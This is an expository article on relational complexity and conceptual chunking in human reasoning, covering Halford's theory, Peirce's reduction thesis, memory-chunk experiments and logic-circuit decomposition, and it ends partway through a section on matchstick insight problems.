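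They reply that somebody has to assign the names. To know that an event is JTS, a person must consider John, tennis and the school together, which means processing the original ternary relation. By the theory's own count, assigning the name is even a quaternary relation, because it links three participants to a name. The binary relation becomes useful only after somebody has assigned the name.

Halford and colleagues also consider names based on just two participants, such as JT for John and tennis. They argue that these are inadequate if John plays tennis both at the school and at the park. JT would not identify a single event, but it would preserve the relation, because listing both locations under JT gives back exactly the two facts. A better objection to such names is that even JT links a person, a game and a name, so creating it is as complex as the ternary relation it was supposed to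 simplify.

Names can also make information harder to find. An arbitrary label does not show who or what was involved, so someone trying to find where Mark played soccer might have to check every event. The objection is strongest for familiar events, which already have names that people know how to use. For a new task, Halford and colleagues find it implausible that people have a suitable set of names ready.

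### Peirce's reduction thesis

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce studied the same device in the 1890s and called it hypostatic abstraction. It was part of his work on the more general question of how many places the basic relations need for all others to be built from them. His answer, now known as Peirce's reduction thesis, is that three-place relations are enough to build all those with four or more places, but some three-place relations cannot be built from relations with one or two.

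Koshkin (2024), in *Is Peirce's reduction thesis gerrymandered?*, explains the first half with Peirce's example "A sells C to B for the price D". Peirce introduced a transaction, E, and split the sentence in two. One part links A and C to E, and the other links E to B and D. Each part has three places, and the original relation holds whenever some E fits both.

Peirce's argument for the second half is a matter of counting. Linking a place in one relation to a place in another uses up both. If the relations have m and n places and k links connect them, the result has

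m + n − 2k

places. Two ternary relations with one link give 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, as in the sale. Two binary relations with one link give 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, and adding more binary relations in the same way never produces a third place.

Event names seem to refute this. "A gives B to C" holds if there is an act of giving that has A as its giver, B as its gift and C as its recipient. These three binary relations together yield a ternary one. The English mathematician Alfred Kempe had suggested a reduction of this kind in Peirce's lifetime. It works because all three binary relations share the same act, whereas in Peirce's count a link can connect only two places. Peirce eventually answered that sharing the act already involves a three-place relation. If each binary relation has its own variable for the act, the definition must also state that the three acts are identical. Logicians call this three-place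 identity relation teridentity, and it consists of all triples of the form (x, x, x).

Whether the thesis is true therefore depends on the operations it permits:

| Permitted operations | Relations with four or more places | Three-place relations |
|---|---|---|
| Joining projections | Many do not reduce | Many do not reduce, such as x > yz |
| Adding new variables that any number of relations can share | Reduce to binary relations on infinite sets; unsettled on finite sets | Reduce to binary relations on infinite sets; unsettled on finite sets |
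| Adding new variables that each link only two places | Reduce to ternary relations on infinite sets; unsettled on finite sets | Do not reduce to binary relations, unless they consist of independent parts |
| Placing relations side by side, linking two places, negating and reordering | Reduce to ternary relations on any set | Some do not reduce to binary relations, including teridentity |

The first three rows summarise results in Koshkin's *Logical reduction of relations*, and the last is a theorem from Hereth and Pöschel's *Peircean Algebraic Logic and Peirce's Reduction Thesis* (2011). The theorem holds for any set with at least two elements. The philosopher Robert Burch had proved a similar theorem in 1991, but he allowed relations to be placed side by side only in the last step of a construction. Hereth and Pöschel removed this restriction, which left more constructions to rule out and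 so made the second half of the thesis much harder to prove.

Finite sets cause trouble in the middle rows because the new variables must take their values from the same set as the old ones, and a large relation can have more instances than the set has members to name them. Peirce does not seem to have worried about this, and was willing to add new objects whenever he needed them.

Because the answer depends on which operations are permitted, critics have suspected that Peirce's defenders chose the rules to get the answer they wanted. Koshkin responds by allowing any of the usual logical operations but writing out the identities they leave implicit. Whenever a variable occurs in several places, an explicit identity relation has to connect those places. On infinite sets, teridentity then remains irreducible whichever of these operations are used.

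The same reasoning applies to transitive inference. When its three projections are joined, each statement occurs in two of them and again in the finished triple, so each needs a three-place identity. By Peirce's standard, then, the join does not reduce the relation to binary ones. This agrees with Halford's classification, but it is a result about logic, not mental effort. It may take very little effort to notice that the same name occurs in two statements.

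The first half of the thesis does not conflict with a human limit of four variables either. It implies that steps with three variables are enough to build any relation, given suitable new variables, but people still have to find those variables and keep track of the results. The number of steps can also be large. On an infinite set, a relation with n places needs n − 2 ternary relations, unless it consists of independent parts. On finite sets it may need more. Koshkin shows that a four-place relation on three objects, devised by the philosopher Hans Herzberger, needs four ternary relations instead of two, and that no fixed number is enough for all four-place relations on all finite sets.

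For infinite sets, Hereth and Pöschel's proof packs two values into one. They choose a function μ that gives every pair of values its own code, a single value from the same set. A four-place instance (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) becomes (x₁, x₂, μ(x₃, x₄)), which has three places. The function is also a ternary relation, since it links two values to their code. No information is lost, but anyone who needs x₃ or x₄ separately has to decode the third value first.

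## Conceptual chunking: packing several variables into one

Like the codes in Hereth and Pöschel's proof, a conceptual chunk puts one value in the place of several, but many combinations may share that value. A car that covers 60 km in one hour and a car that covers 120 km in two hours both have a speed of 60 km/h. Halford and colleagues give three principles for chunks:

1. A chunk acts as a single entity in a relation. It can fill one of the places or be part of the relation's name.
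2. A person cannot represent any relation between the items inside the chunk.
3. A person can represent relations between the chunk and other items or chunks.

A driver who reads 60 km/h on the speedometer can compare it with the speed limit without thinking about distance or time. But Halford, Andrews and colleagues (2012) point out in *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development* that the driver cannot work out from the reading alone how the speed would change if the same distance took half the time. To answer that, the driver has to go back to speed, distance and time as three separate variables.

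### From velocity to force

People can use chunks to build other chunks. Halford and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts from physics. Velocity is distance divided by time, V = s/t, and relates three variables, counting velocity itself. Acceleration is the change from one velocity to another, divided by the time the change takes. If both velocities are chunks, this relation has four variables, which is just within the proposed limit. Force is mass times acceleration, and if acceleration is a chunk, this relation has only three variables.

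| Concept | With chunks | Variables | Without chunks | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | V = s/t | 3 | V = s/t | 3 |
| Acceleration | A = (V₂ − V₁)/t | 4 | A = (s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t | 6 |
| Force | F = MA | 3 | F = M(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t | 7 |

Suppose a car first covers 20 metres in 2 seconds and later covers 60 metres in 3 seconds. Its velocities are 10 and 20 metres per second. If the change in velocity takes 5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. If the car has a mass of 1,000 kg, the force is 2,000 newtons. The force depends on six measurements, but a person doing this calculation never has to relate more than four quantities at once.

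Force takes the most measurements to work out, yet with chunks it has fewer variables than acceleration. The number of variables a person has to relate therefore depends on how they have chunked the concept, not on how many measurements it takes. Halford and colleagues consider a major function of expertise to be providing chunks that reduce the load while keeping the concept's important features.

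### Conceptual chunks and memory chunks

The term "chunk" comes from research on memory. The psychologist George Miller proposed in 1956 that people can recode several items as one familiar unit. *Chunking and data compression in verbal short-term memory* (2021) recounts his suggestion that short-term memory is limited by the number of chunks, not by the number of items or the amount of information. Someone who knows the word "cat" can remember it as one chunk instead of three letters.

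A memory chunk, such as a word remembered in place of its letters, contains particular items, so anyone who remembers the word can spell it. A conceptual chunk packs variables, which can take many values. Someone who unpacks a car's speed of 60 km/h recovers the rule that speed is distance divided by time, but can't tell from the speed alone how far the car went or for how long. They have to remember those values separately or look them up.

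Memory chunks can also be patterns that a person has never seen before. Chekaf, Cowan and Mathy (2016), in *Chunk Formation in Immediate Memory and How It Relates to Data Compression*, give the example of AQAQAQ, which people can remember as "AQ three times". They call this lossless compression because the rule is shorter than the string but restores it exactly. Speed is not a lossless compression, but memory chunks can lose information too. *Organization in Working Memory is Driven by the Compressibility of Information* describes an experiment on chunks that people formed on the spot. The researchers expected people to save room in memory by remembering the material less accurately, and used the patterns in it to predict their errors.

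### How memory chunks free capacity

The best-known evidence for chunks comes from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players positions from the middle of a game. Beginners could put about four pieces back in the right place, advanced players about eight and masters about 16. When the experimenters shuffled the pieces at random, the masters did no better than beginners. Chase and Simon concluded that experienced players remember familiar groups of pieces as chunks.

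Such an advantage could arise because a chunk takes up less room in working memory than its parts. Alternatively, the parts may take up just as much room, but people use long-term knowledge to fill in any they forget. Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019), in *How does chunking help working memory*, separated these explanations by testing how well people remembered other items held in mind alongside the chunk. If a chunk takes up less room, people should remember those items better too.

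Their first experiment supported this. Twenty students memorized several groups of two or four words, and then had to remember two lists at a time. They recalled a list of new words better when the other list was a group they had memorized. Memorized groups of four words took up no more room in memory than groups of two. But each word occurred in only one group, so students could have remembered just the first word of a group and recalled the rest from it.

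Thalmann and colleagues prevented this in a second experiment by using well-known acronyms, which share letters with one another. Another 20 students saw three rows of letters, one letter at a time. Two rows always contained three letters in an unfamiliar order, and the remaining row contained an acronym, a single letter or another unfamiliar set. A third experiment was the same, except that students had to keep repeating "ba bi bu" so that they could not rehearse the letters. The table shows the share of letters they recalled correctly.

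| | Single letter | Acronym | Unfamiliar letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to rehearse | 74% | 80% | 67% |
| Repeating "ba bi bu" | 71% | 64% | 47% |

In the second experiment, an acronym in the first row improved memory for the rows after it, though less than a single letter did. An acronym in the last row did not improve memory for the earlier rows. Thalmann and colleagues explain that people cannot recognise an acronym until they have taken in all its letters. By then the letters have already interfered with memory for the earlier rows, so replacing them with a chunk only makes room for later rows. *The Flexibility of Working Memory in Drawing on Episodic Long-Term Memory Representations* reports the same pattern for learned word pairs.

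These results also count against the idea that every chunk takes up the same amount of room in memory. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan describe experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether these were single words or learned pairs. But each word belonged to only one pair, a weakness shared by the word groups in Thalmann's first experiment. With acronyms, chunk size still mattered when students could not rehearse.

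Recoding may not always be worth the effort. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* reports six experiments in which three-word chunks seemed to free capacity, but with two-word chunks people seemed only to be filling gaps from long-term memory. One possible reason is that a two-word chunk saves too little to justify the effort of recoding.

Chekaf and colleagues tested chunks that people had not learned beforehand. They showed 67 students 51 sequences of one to eight shapes, which varied in shape, colour and size, and asked them to reproduce each sequence in order. The sequence "small black square, small black triangle, small white square, small white triangle" is easy to compress because all four shapes are small and the colours come in pairs. Students remembered about three shapes when there was no pattern, and the number rose steadily as the sequences became more compressible.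 They also remembered more when the order of the shapes made the pattern easier to notice.

Mathy, Chekaf and Cowan (2018), in *Simple and Complex Working Memory Tasks Allow Similar Benefits of Information Compression*, expected this advantage to disappear if people had no spare time to look for patterns. They had 94 students check sums such as 7 + 2 = 10 between the shapes. This lowered the average span from 3.45 shapes to 1.94, but patterns helped about as much as before. Across both versions of the task, students managed 3.35 shapes with a pattern and about 2.0 without one.

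All these experiments measured storage. They support the principle that a chunk can act as a single entity, but they do not test the other two principles, because participants never had to relate a chunk to anything else or use a relation inside it. If the finding about timing also applies to reasoning, chunking will help least when a person meets all the variables of a problem at once and has to take them in before packing any.

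### A neural model of chunking

Halford and colleagues use the network described earlier, in which each additional variable multiplies the number of units, to explain why chunking reduces the processing load. Each thing is represented by a vector, a list of numbers giving the activity of each unit. In the simplest version, with vectors of length ten, the vector for the number 2 has a 1 in second place and zeros everywhere else.

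To store 2 + 3 = 5, the network uses four vectors of ten numbers each, one vector each for "plus", 2, 3 and 5. It takes one number from each vector and multiplies the four together, and it does this for every possible combination, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 products. Each product has its own binding unit. In this simple version only one of the products is 1, so a single binding unit stands for the whole fact. The network stores other facts by adding their products to the same units, so they need no extra units.

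To find 2 + 3, the network takes the vectors for "plus", 2 and 3, multiplies them by what it has stored and adds up the results. This produces the vector for 5. Given "plus", 3 and the sum 5, it produces the missing number, 2. If it has also stored multiplication facts, changing "plus" to "times" in 2 + 3 produces 6.

With vectors of length ten, a binary relation needs 1,000 binding units, a ternary one 10,000 and a quaternary one 100,000. Chunking reduces the number of units by merging vectors. Halford and colleagues write a ternary relation as r(a, b, c), and as r(a, b/c) once b and c are chunked. If the chunk also has a vector of length ten, the network needs only 1,000 binding units.

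The saving depends on how the network merges the vectors. Halford and colleagues suggest several methods, including adding the vectors and placing them end to end. The last row of this table adds a method that keeps every combination of b and c separate, for comparison:

| How the network represents b and c | Length of the chunk's vector | Binding units |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | no chunk | 10,000 |
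| Adds the two vectors | 10 | 1,000 |
| Places them end to end | 20 | 2,000 |
| Gives every combination its own unit | 100 | 10,000 |

Placing the vectors end to end reduces the number of units because the network then has binding units for a with b and for a with c, but none for b with c. Both b and c can still affect a, but the relation between b and c and the relation among all three are no longer available. A chunk that kept every combination separate would not reduce the number of units. If activity is spread over several units, ten units can represent more than ten combinations, but similar patterns then interfere with one another. To unpack the chunk, the network has to separate the vectors again and connect them through the full set of 10,000 units.

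The network can also pack a whole statement into one vector. "John shouted at Tom, which caused Tom to hit John" contains two binary relations inside a third. Once the network has turned the shouting and the hitting into chunks, "cause" relates two things. The network can unpack the chunks later, one level at a time.

The number of units does not strictly limit which relations a network can represent. In one simulation, Halford and colleagues removed 93.75% of the binding units from a network for quaternary relations with vectors of length 16, leaving no more units than in a complete network for ternary relations. The reduced network could still reliably tell stored facts from others. Such networks work best when they store few facts for their size. The model therefore explains why chunking is useful, but it does not show that a brain with too few units for a full quaternary relation would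 have to chunk.

### The dispute with Plate

Tony Plate, who commented on the 1998 article, had developed a network that avoids this growth. It uses circular convolution, which combines two vectors into one of the same length. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), for example, have nine products. Circular convolution adds these in three groups:

(3 + 2 + 0, 0 + 6 + 0, 1 + 0 + 0) = (5, 6, 1)

Plate's network represents "John loves Mary" by combining the vector for John with the role of lover and the vector for Mary with the role of the person loved, then adding the results. The whole statement then fits into a vector no longer than the one for John, and this vector can be part of another statement. The network can recover only an approximate vector for John, which it has to compare with a list of known vectors.

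Plate, who calls these vectors holographic reduced representations (HRRs), argued that "every vector in a HRRs model is already a chunk". Halford and colleagues agreed in their reply that the vectors act as single entities and can be related to other things. But the vectors also represent the relations inside them, which the second principle rules out. They argue that if every vector is already a chunk, the network cannot have both a packed and an unpacked version of the same concept.

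Halford and colleagues also argue that a chunk should stand for a class of cases. The chunk "60" covers 60/1, 120/2 and every other distance and time with the same ratio. In Plate's network, 60/1 and 120/2 would have the same vector only by accident, because the network starts from random vectors. They accept that somebody could add a chunking mechanism to the network, but as they understood it, Plate's network did not have one.

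The argument about classes works well for speed but not for all of their own chunks. When their network packs "John shouted at Tom" into one vector, the chunk stands for a single event. Placing vectors end to end does not create classes either, because a distance of 60 and a time of 1 give a different result from a distance of 120 and a time of 2, even though the speed is the same. To get the same chunk for both, the network has to calculate the speed or learn which cases belong together. Plate's vectors are more like the word "cat", since they take up less room but still let the network recover the parts. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "chunk" should mean.

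### When people can form a chunk

According to Halford and colleagues, chunking is a form of learning that takes time. People need repeated experience in which the same elements always go with the same chunk. Speed meets this condition because 120 km in two hours is always 60 km/h. The researchers recommend measuring capacity with new material because people have not yet had time to learn to chunk it.

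Chekaf's experiment suggests that new material does not always prevent chunking. The students were very unlikely to have seen any of the sequences before, but they could still use a pattern to remember more shapes. They formed chunks from familiar properties such as "small", so the experiment doesn't show that people can pack interacting variables just as quickly. Even so, anyone who uses new material to prevent chunking should also check it for patterns.

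A variable that never changes is an exception, because people can pack it without losing anything. Halford and colleagues give the example of a family in which Jenny is the mother of Tom, Mary and Jill. "Mother of" is a binary relation, but if the mother is always Jenny, her name can become part of the relation's name. "Jenny is the mother of" is then a unary relation with three instances, one for each child.

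In their reply they apply this to two sets of equations:

- x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8, x + 3 = 8
- x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5, x + 1 = 6

Every equation has five symbols, so the two sets are equally complex by symbol count. Halford and colleagues count three variables in the first set but only two in the second, because the number added there is always 1. They expect the second set to be easier, but they offer this as an intuition, not an experimental result.

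Better evidence comes from children. Phillips, Wilson and Halford discuss it in *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, which describes chunking using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies things through the mappings between them. One task is to find the figure missing from a grid. If the rows differ in shape and the columns in colour, the solver has to combine the two to find, say, a green triangle. Category theorists call this combination a product, and mappings from the product recover the shape and the colour. If every figure is red, the coloured figures match the plain shapes one to one, so the solver can ignore colour. Children under about five could generally solve only this simpler version.

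Other chunks merge distinct things. Phillips, Wilson and Halford imagine showing someone small triangles, small circles and large squares, and asking whether there are more triangles and circles than shapes. The person has to consider three classes and the larger class they form together. But if the question is whether there are more small shapes than shapes, the person can treat triangles and circles as one class, which leaves only two classes to combine. Phillips, Wilson and Halford describe this chunk as a mapping that recodes every triangle and circle as a member of the new class. Each figure still counts towards the total, but the new class does not show whether it is a triangle or a circle.

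## What can no longer be reached inside a chunk

Chunking reduces mental load by making some information inaccessible. Halford and colleagues mainly discuss the relations among the packed variables, but people can also lose access to other information, which they may need for different questions.

Their restaurant example, in which money, the occasion and hunger modify one another's effects, illustrates most of these losses. This table adds invented amounts:

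| Money | Occasion | Cost if not hungry | Cost if hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | Ordinary evening | $20 | $20 |
| Little | Anniversary | $30 | $30 |
| Plenty | Ordinary evening | $30 | $50 |
| Plenty | Anniversary | $100 | $150 |

The full relation has four variables: money, occasion, hunger and the cost of dinner. Someone who is rarely hungry in the evening might pack money and occasion into one variable, a budget of $20, $30 or $100. That leaves only budget, hunger and cost.

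### Losses within one chunk

When variables are packed into one chunk, the relation among them can no longer be reached. For example, an anniversary adds $10 to the budget of a person with little money and $70 to the budget of a person with plenty. Nobody can work this out from a budget of $30, because it no longer represents money and occasion separately. Similarly, Halford and colleagues suggest in their reply to commentators that a child who has to put A, B and C in order might treat them as "the first one and the rest". The child then knows that A comes before the others but cannot compare B with C.

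Packing a variable into a chunk can hide its relation to something outside the chunk. Hunger raises the cost of dinner for people with plenty of money but not for people with little. Someone who knows only that the budget is $30 cannot tell whether hunger will raise the cost, because the diner could be poor and celebrating or rich and having an ordinary evening. Whether the relation is lost depends on how the person forms the chunk. In Halford's network, a chunk that places two vectors end to end still lets each of them influence a third variable. A budget is a single amount, so money cannot influence the cost separately.

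Once the variables are chunked, people can no longer reach the joint relation of all of them. How much hunger adds to the budget depends on money and occasion together. It adds nothing when money is short. When money is plentiful, it adds $20 on an ordinary evening and $50 on an anniversary. Someone using the chunk can still learn that hunger adds $50 to a budget of $100, but not whether the money, the anniversary or the combination is responsible. Even the end-to-end chunk loses this relation, because the network has no units that combine all three influences.

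A chunk doesn't show which member of a class it stands for. A budget of $30, for example, covers two different situations. A waiter doesn't need to know which one applies, but a friend deciding whether to bring a present does. Losing this information is different from losing the relations between the variables. A person may remember that tonight is an anniversary and that money is short without knowing how the two affect spending, or may know how they affect spending but forget what day it is.

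People can also combine several relations between the same things. For example, a mare is the mother of her foal, loves it and feeds it. Halford and colleagues point out that a network can combine these three relations into a single idea of motherhood or process each separately, but that combining them does not define how they relate to one another. Someone with only the combined idea could not represent that the mare feeds the foal because she loves it.

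### Links between two chunks

A fifth loss occurs only when there are at least two chunks. Halford and colleagues write their example of Tom hitting John for shouting at him as

cause(shout-at(John, Tom), hit(Tom, John))

If a person packs "John shouted at Tom" into one chunk and "Tom hit John" into another, the only information left is that one event caused the other. The packed form no longer shows that the person who shouted is the person who got hit. It would be the same if John had shouted at Tom and then hit him. Unpacking only the second event does not help, because "Tom hit John" does not include who shouted.

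The general pattern is cause(shout-at(x, y), hit(y, x)), where x and y must each stand for the same person throughout. STAR, a model of analogical reasoning that Halford developed with several colleagues, can restore these links by unpacking one level at a time. Suppose it compares the story of John and Tom with one in which Mary shouted at Wendy, which caused Wendy to hit Mary:

1. STAR matches the two "cause" relations while the events are still packed. This pairs one shouting with the other and one hitting with the other.
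2. It unpacks the two shouting events and pairs John with Mary and Tom with Wendy.
3. It unpacks the two hitting events. Tom hit John and Wendy hit Mary, so the pairs from the previous step still fit.

If Mary had hit Wendy instead, the last step would pair Tom with Mary and John with Wendy, which contradicts the earlier pairs. STAR has a bias towards keeping its earlier pairs, and it gives a comparison a lower score if the pairs conflict. The model never has to process both events in full at once, but it must carry the pairs from one step to the next. A person who forgot them would have no reason to prefer one story to the other.

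Packing by role hides different links than packing by event. A network could record "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Wendy" only as a set of people who love and a set of people who are loved. Halford and colleagues note that nobody could then tell whether John loves Mary or Wendy. A person who packs each event can still unpack it to see who did what to whom, but the packed events do not show when the same person appears in two of them.

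Andrews and colleagues use packing by role in their analysis of the Tower of London puzzle. In one problem, a yellow disk lies on top of a white one on pole 1. The solver has to move yellow to pole 3, white to pole 2, and then yellow back to pole 1. Each move has a disk and a destination, so the three moves would make six variables, although yellow is the disk in two of them. Andrews and colleagues reduce these to four by packing the disks in the first two moves into one chunk, white/yellow, and their destinations into another, 2/3. The solver can then plan the final move knowing that two disks have to go to two poles first. To make those first two moves, the solver must unpack the chunks and recover which disk goes to which pole.

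### When a chunk loses nothing that matters

Losing information does no harm if nobody needs it, and a method from logic circuit design can test this exactly. In the 1950s, Robert Ashenhurst worked out when engineers can replace several of a circuit's inputs with fewer signals without changing its output. Applied to a chunk, the method uses a table with a column for each combination of values of the packed variables, a row for each outside condition, and the answer in each cell. Combinations can share a label exactly when their columns are identical, so the smallest number of labels the chunk needs is the number of different columns.

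Suppose a driver combines distance and time into one variable. The driver has travelled 60 or 120 km in one or two hours without stopping. The driver wants to know whether the average speed was above a limit of 50 or 100 km/h, and whether a break is due under a rule that requires a rest after 1.5 hours.

| Question | 60 km in 1 hour | 60 km in 2 hours | 120 km in 1 hour | 120 km in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
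| Faster than 50 km/h? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Faster than 100 km/h? | no | no | yes | no |
| Due a break? | no | yes | no | yes |

If only the 50 km/h limit matters, there are two different columns, and the labels "over" and "not over" are enough. Adding the 100 km/h limit makes three different columns, which need three labels. The columns for 60 km in one hour and 120 km in two hours are still identical, so they can share a label. Speed is a suitable chunk here, with the labels 30, 60 and 120 km/h, and the driver loses nothing by forgetting the distance and time. Further speed limits would not require more labels, because two trips at the same speed always get the same answer.

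The rule about breaks treats those two trips differently. All four columns are now different, so the driver needs four labels. At 60 km/h, a driver who has travelled for one hour can continue, but one who has travelled for two must stop. The same chunk keeps everything relevant to the speed limits but not the answer to the question about breaks. A chunk is therefore safe to use only for a particular question, or for a set of questions decided in advance.

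The reasoning is general. Let y be a combination of the packed variables, z an outside condition and f(y, z) the answer. A chunk is a function g that gives each combination a label. It is safe if some other function h can work out every answer from the label and the condition alone:

f(y, z) = h(g(y), z)

If two combinations have the same label, h must give them the same answer under every condition, so their columns must be identical. Conversely, if only identical columns share a label, h can look up the answer in any column with that label. Lee and Ye prove this for circuits in *A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits*, and also show that any other safe set of labels must subdivide the groups the test produces.

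With four labels for four combinations, the driver has merely renamed the combinations. That is partly because the example is so small. If the distance could also be 180 km and the time three hours, there would be nine combinations:

| Label | Combinations |
|---|---|
| At most 50 km/h, break due | 60 km in 2 or 3 hours; 120 km in 3 hours |
| Over 50 but at most 100 km/h, no break due | 60 km in 1 hour |
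| Over 50 but at most 100 km/h, break due | 120 km in 2 hours; 180 km in 2 or 3 hours |
| Over 100 km/h, no break due | 120 or 180 km in 1 hour |

Four labels are still enough to answer all three questions. The chunk is useful again, but it now combines a range of speeds with whether a break is due, rather than representing speed alone. A driver would have to learn it for this purpose.

Engineers measure the saving in yes-or-no signals, while Halford and colleagues count variables. According to the lecture slides *Functional Decomposition* (2003), k signals can replace the packed inputs exactly when the table has at most 2ᵏ different columns. Lee and Ye count this as an improvement only if there are fewer signals than inputs. In the small example, the three speed labels need two signals, as many as the two distances and two times need together, so by this standard the driver gains nothing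 by using speed. Halford and colleagues would count a reduction from two variables to one, however many values the new variable has. But as the previous section showed, a chunk that keeps every combination separate saves no units in their own network, so the number of labels matters to their account too, even though relational complexity counts only variables. In the larger example there is a saving by both measures, because the distances and times together need four signals and the four labels need two.

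### A label that records a relation

Lee and Ye's main example is a circuit with four inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. They pack x₁ and x₄ together and leave x₂ and x₃ outside. The table shows the output:

| x₂ and x₃ | x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₄ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₄ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₄ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

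There are only two different columns, one for when x₁ and x₄ are the same and one for when they differ. A single yes-or-no label is therefore enough, and it records whether these two packed inputs are the same.

The circuit is compatible with Halford's principle that a person cannot represent a relation between items inside a chunk, if the principle concerns what a person can do with the packed items. The label "same" records that the relation holds, but not the items it holds between. Someone who knows only the label therefore cannot use sameness as a relation, because to infer x₄ from x₁ they would need x₁ as a separate variable again. The circuit does conflict with the principle if the principle means that a chunk carries no information about how its items are related.

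Lee and Ye also connect the test with the method of splitting and rejoining tables. The circuit's original table has a column for each input and one for the output. They add the label as a new column and split the table at that column. One part links x₁ and x₄ to the label, and the other links the label, x₂ and x₃ to the output. Joining the two parts on the label gives back every original row and no false ones. The reduction technique could not have found this split because the label, like the product of y and z in the earlier example, is not a column in the original table.

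If the label is not safe, the join produces false rows. In the restaurant example, one part of the split table would link little money and an anniversary to a budget of $30. The other would link a budget of $30 and hunger to dinners costing either $30 or $50. Joining them produces a row in which a person with little money who is hungry on an anniversary spends $50, which never happens. Someone who reasons from the budget could make the same mistake.

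### What to pack and what to keep outside

The number of labels also depends on which variables a person packs. *Machine Learning by Function Decomposition* (Zupan, Bohanec and colleagues, 1997) gives an abstract example with three variables. An everyday version is a household that can get online through either a mobile connection or a cable and router. The cable connection is only as fast as the slower of its two parts, and the household uses whichever connection is faster. The mobile connection and the router can each be slow, medium or fast, but the cable can only be slow or fast.

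The example includes 11 of the 18 possible combinations, together with their results. Zupan and colleagues compared the three ways of packing two variables and leaving one outside:

| Packed variables | Labels needed for the 11 known cases | Labels needed for all 18 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Router and cable | 3 | 3 |
| Mobile connection and cable | 4 | 5 |
| Mobile connection and router | 5 | 6 |

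The figures for all 18 cases come from applying the column test to the complete rule. Packing the router with the cable is best because only the slower of the two affects the result. This chunk also has an obvious meaning, the speed of the cable connection. Zupan and colleagues' program, HINT, uses such comparisons to discover useful intermediate concepts from examples.

In the other two rows, the missing cases make the chunk look safer than it is. For example, when a fast cable is combined with a slow or a medium mobile connection, both outcomes are known only for a fast router, which gives the household a fast connection either way. Zupan and colleagues' method therefore gives the two combinations the same label. With a slow router, however, one would give a slow connection and the other a medium one. A person who learns chunks from experience runs the same risk. Halford and colleagues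 require that the same elements always go with the same chunk, but this doesn't ensure that the person has met the cases in which two members of the chunk behave differently.

Missing cases also make the labels harder to find. A combination with few known answers may be compatible with two others that conflict with each other, so the choice of which to group it with matters. Zupan and colleagues treat this as a map-colouring problem, in which combinations with conflicting answers must have different colours and the aim is to use as few colours as possible. Finding the minimum takes too long even for quite small tables, so their program uses a faster method that may use more colours than necessary.

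Another option is to keep a packed variable available outside the chunk as well. Lee and Ye allow this, and the chunk then only has to distinguish combinations that have the same value of the shared variable. A driver with a speedometer and a clock can answer all three questions in the small driving example, because the clock separates the two trips at 60 km/h. But the driver now has to handle both speed and time instead of speed alone. This does not matter if checking the limit and deciding on a break are separate decisions. If the driver has to consider them together, keeping the time available cancels the chunk's reduction in the number of variables.

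### Temporary and permanent loss

Andrews and colleagues describe chunking as a "temporary loss of access" to the relations that make up a concept. This is accurate for a driver who reads a speedometer and knows how speed depends on distance and time. A child in the passenger seat may know that 60 is faster than 50 but have never learned what the numbers measure. The child can compare the reading with a speed limit as well as the driver can. But the child cannot unpack speed into distance and time, even with more effort or spare working memory, until someone teaches them the relation.

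Splitting the original relation into two tables makes the difference clear. One table links distance and time to speed, and the other links speed to the answer about the limit. The driver has both tables but normally uses only the second, which is the only one the child has. An observer who asked only about speed limits could not tell the driver from the child.

Halford and colleagues liken unpacking a chunk to the way many concepts develop in children, starting as undivided wholes and then separating into dimensions. A child might first judge the size of a box as one thing and only later consider its height and width. In their network, both changes involve turning one vector into several and representing the relation between them. But unpacking restores access to a relation the person already had, while a child who has only the undivided concept has not yet formed that relation.

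Even an expert may be unable to restore everything. Knowing the definition of a chunk is enough to recover some kinds of information but not others:

| What the person wants to recover | What they must still know |
|---|---|
| How money and occasion together determine the budget | How to work out a budget from them |
| How hunger affects people with plenty of money | How money and hunger affect the cost of dinner |
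| How money, occasion and hunger together affect the cost | The original relation with all four variables |
| Whether a $30 budget belongs to an anniversary | The facts about that evening |
| That the person who shouted was the one hit | Who took part in each event |

The second and third rows are the easiest to overlook. The rule for working out a budget does not include hunger, so a person who remembered only that rule could recover money and occasion but still not know how hunger affects the cost. The fourth row applies even to someone who remembers the whole relation. From a budget of $30, they can narrow the evening down to two possibilities, but they need a separate memory to know which one it was.

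A temporary loss can still affect a decision. Halford and colleagues hold that people cannot use the packed and unpacked forms of a relation in the same decision. They can switch between the two, as long as they realise that they need to. Andrews and colleagues assume that people use the least complex representation that is good enough for the task and build a more complex one only when simpler ones prove inadequate. However, nothing on a speedometer shows that it can't be used to answer a question about breaks, so people must notice this themselves.

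### Evidence from experiments

Three lines of research concern whether people can break a chunk apart, retrieve its contents, or recognise how little they know of those contents. None was designed to test Halford's theory.

In *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) gave people false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and asked them to make each one true by moving one stick. VI = VII + I is fairly easy to correct because people readily see VII as a V and two separate sticks, and moving one of those sticks to the VI gives VII = VI + I. XI = III + III is much harder, because people have to slide one of the sticks in the X to turn it into a V, giving VI = III + III. Knoblich and colleagues call X a tight chunk because its two sticks mean nothing separately, and VII a loose chunk because its parts are themselves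 numerals. They predicted that tight chunks would be harder to break, and they predicted which problems would become easier after practice on others. The results of four experiments agreed with these predictions.

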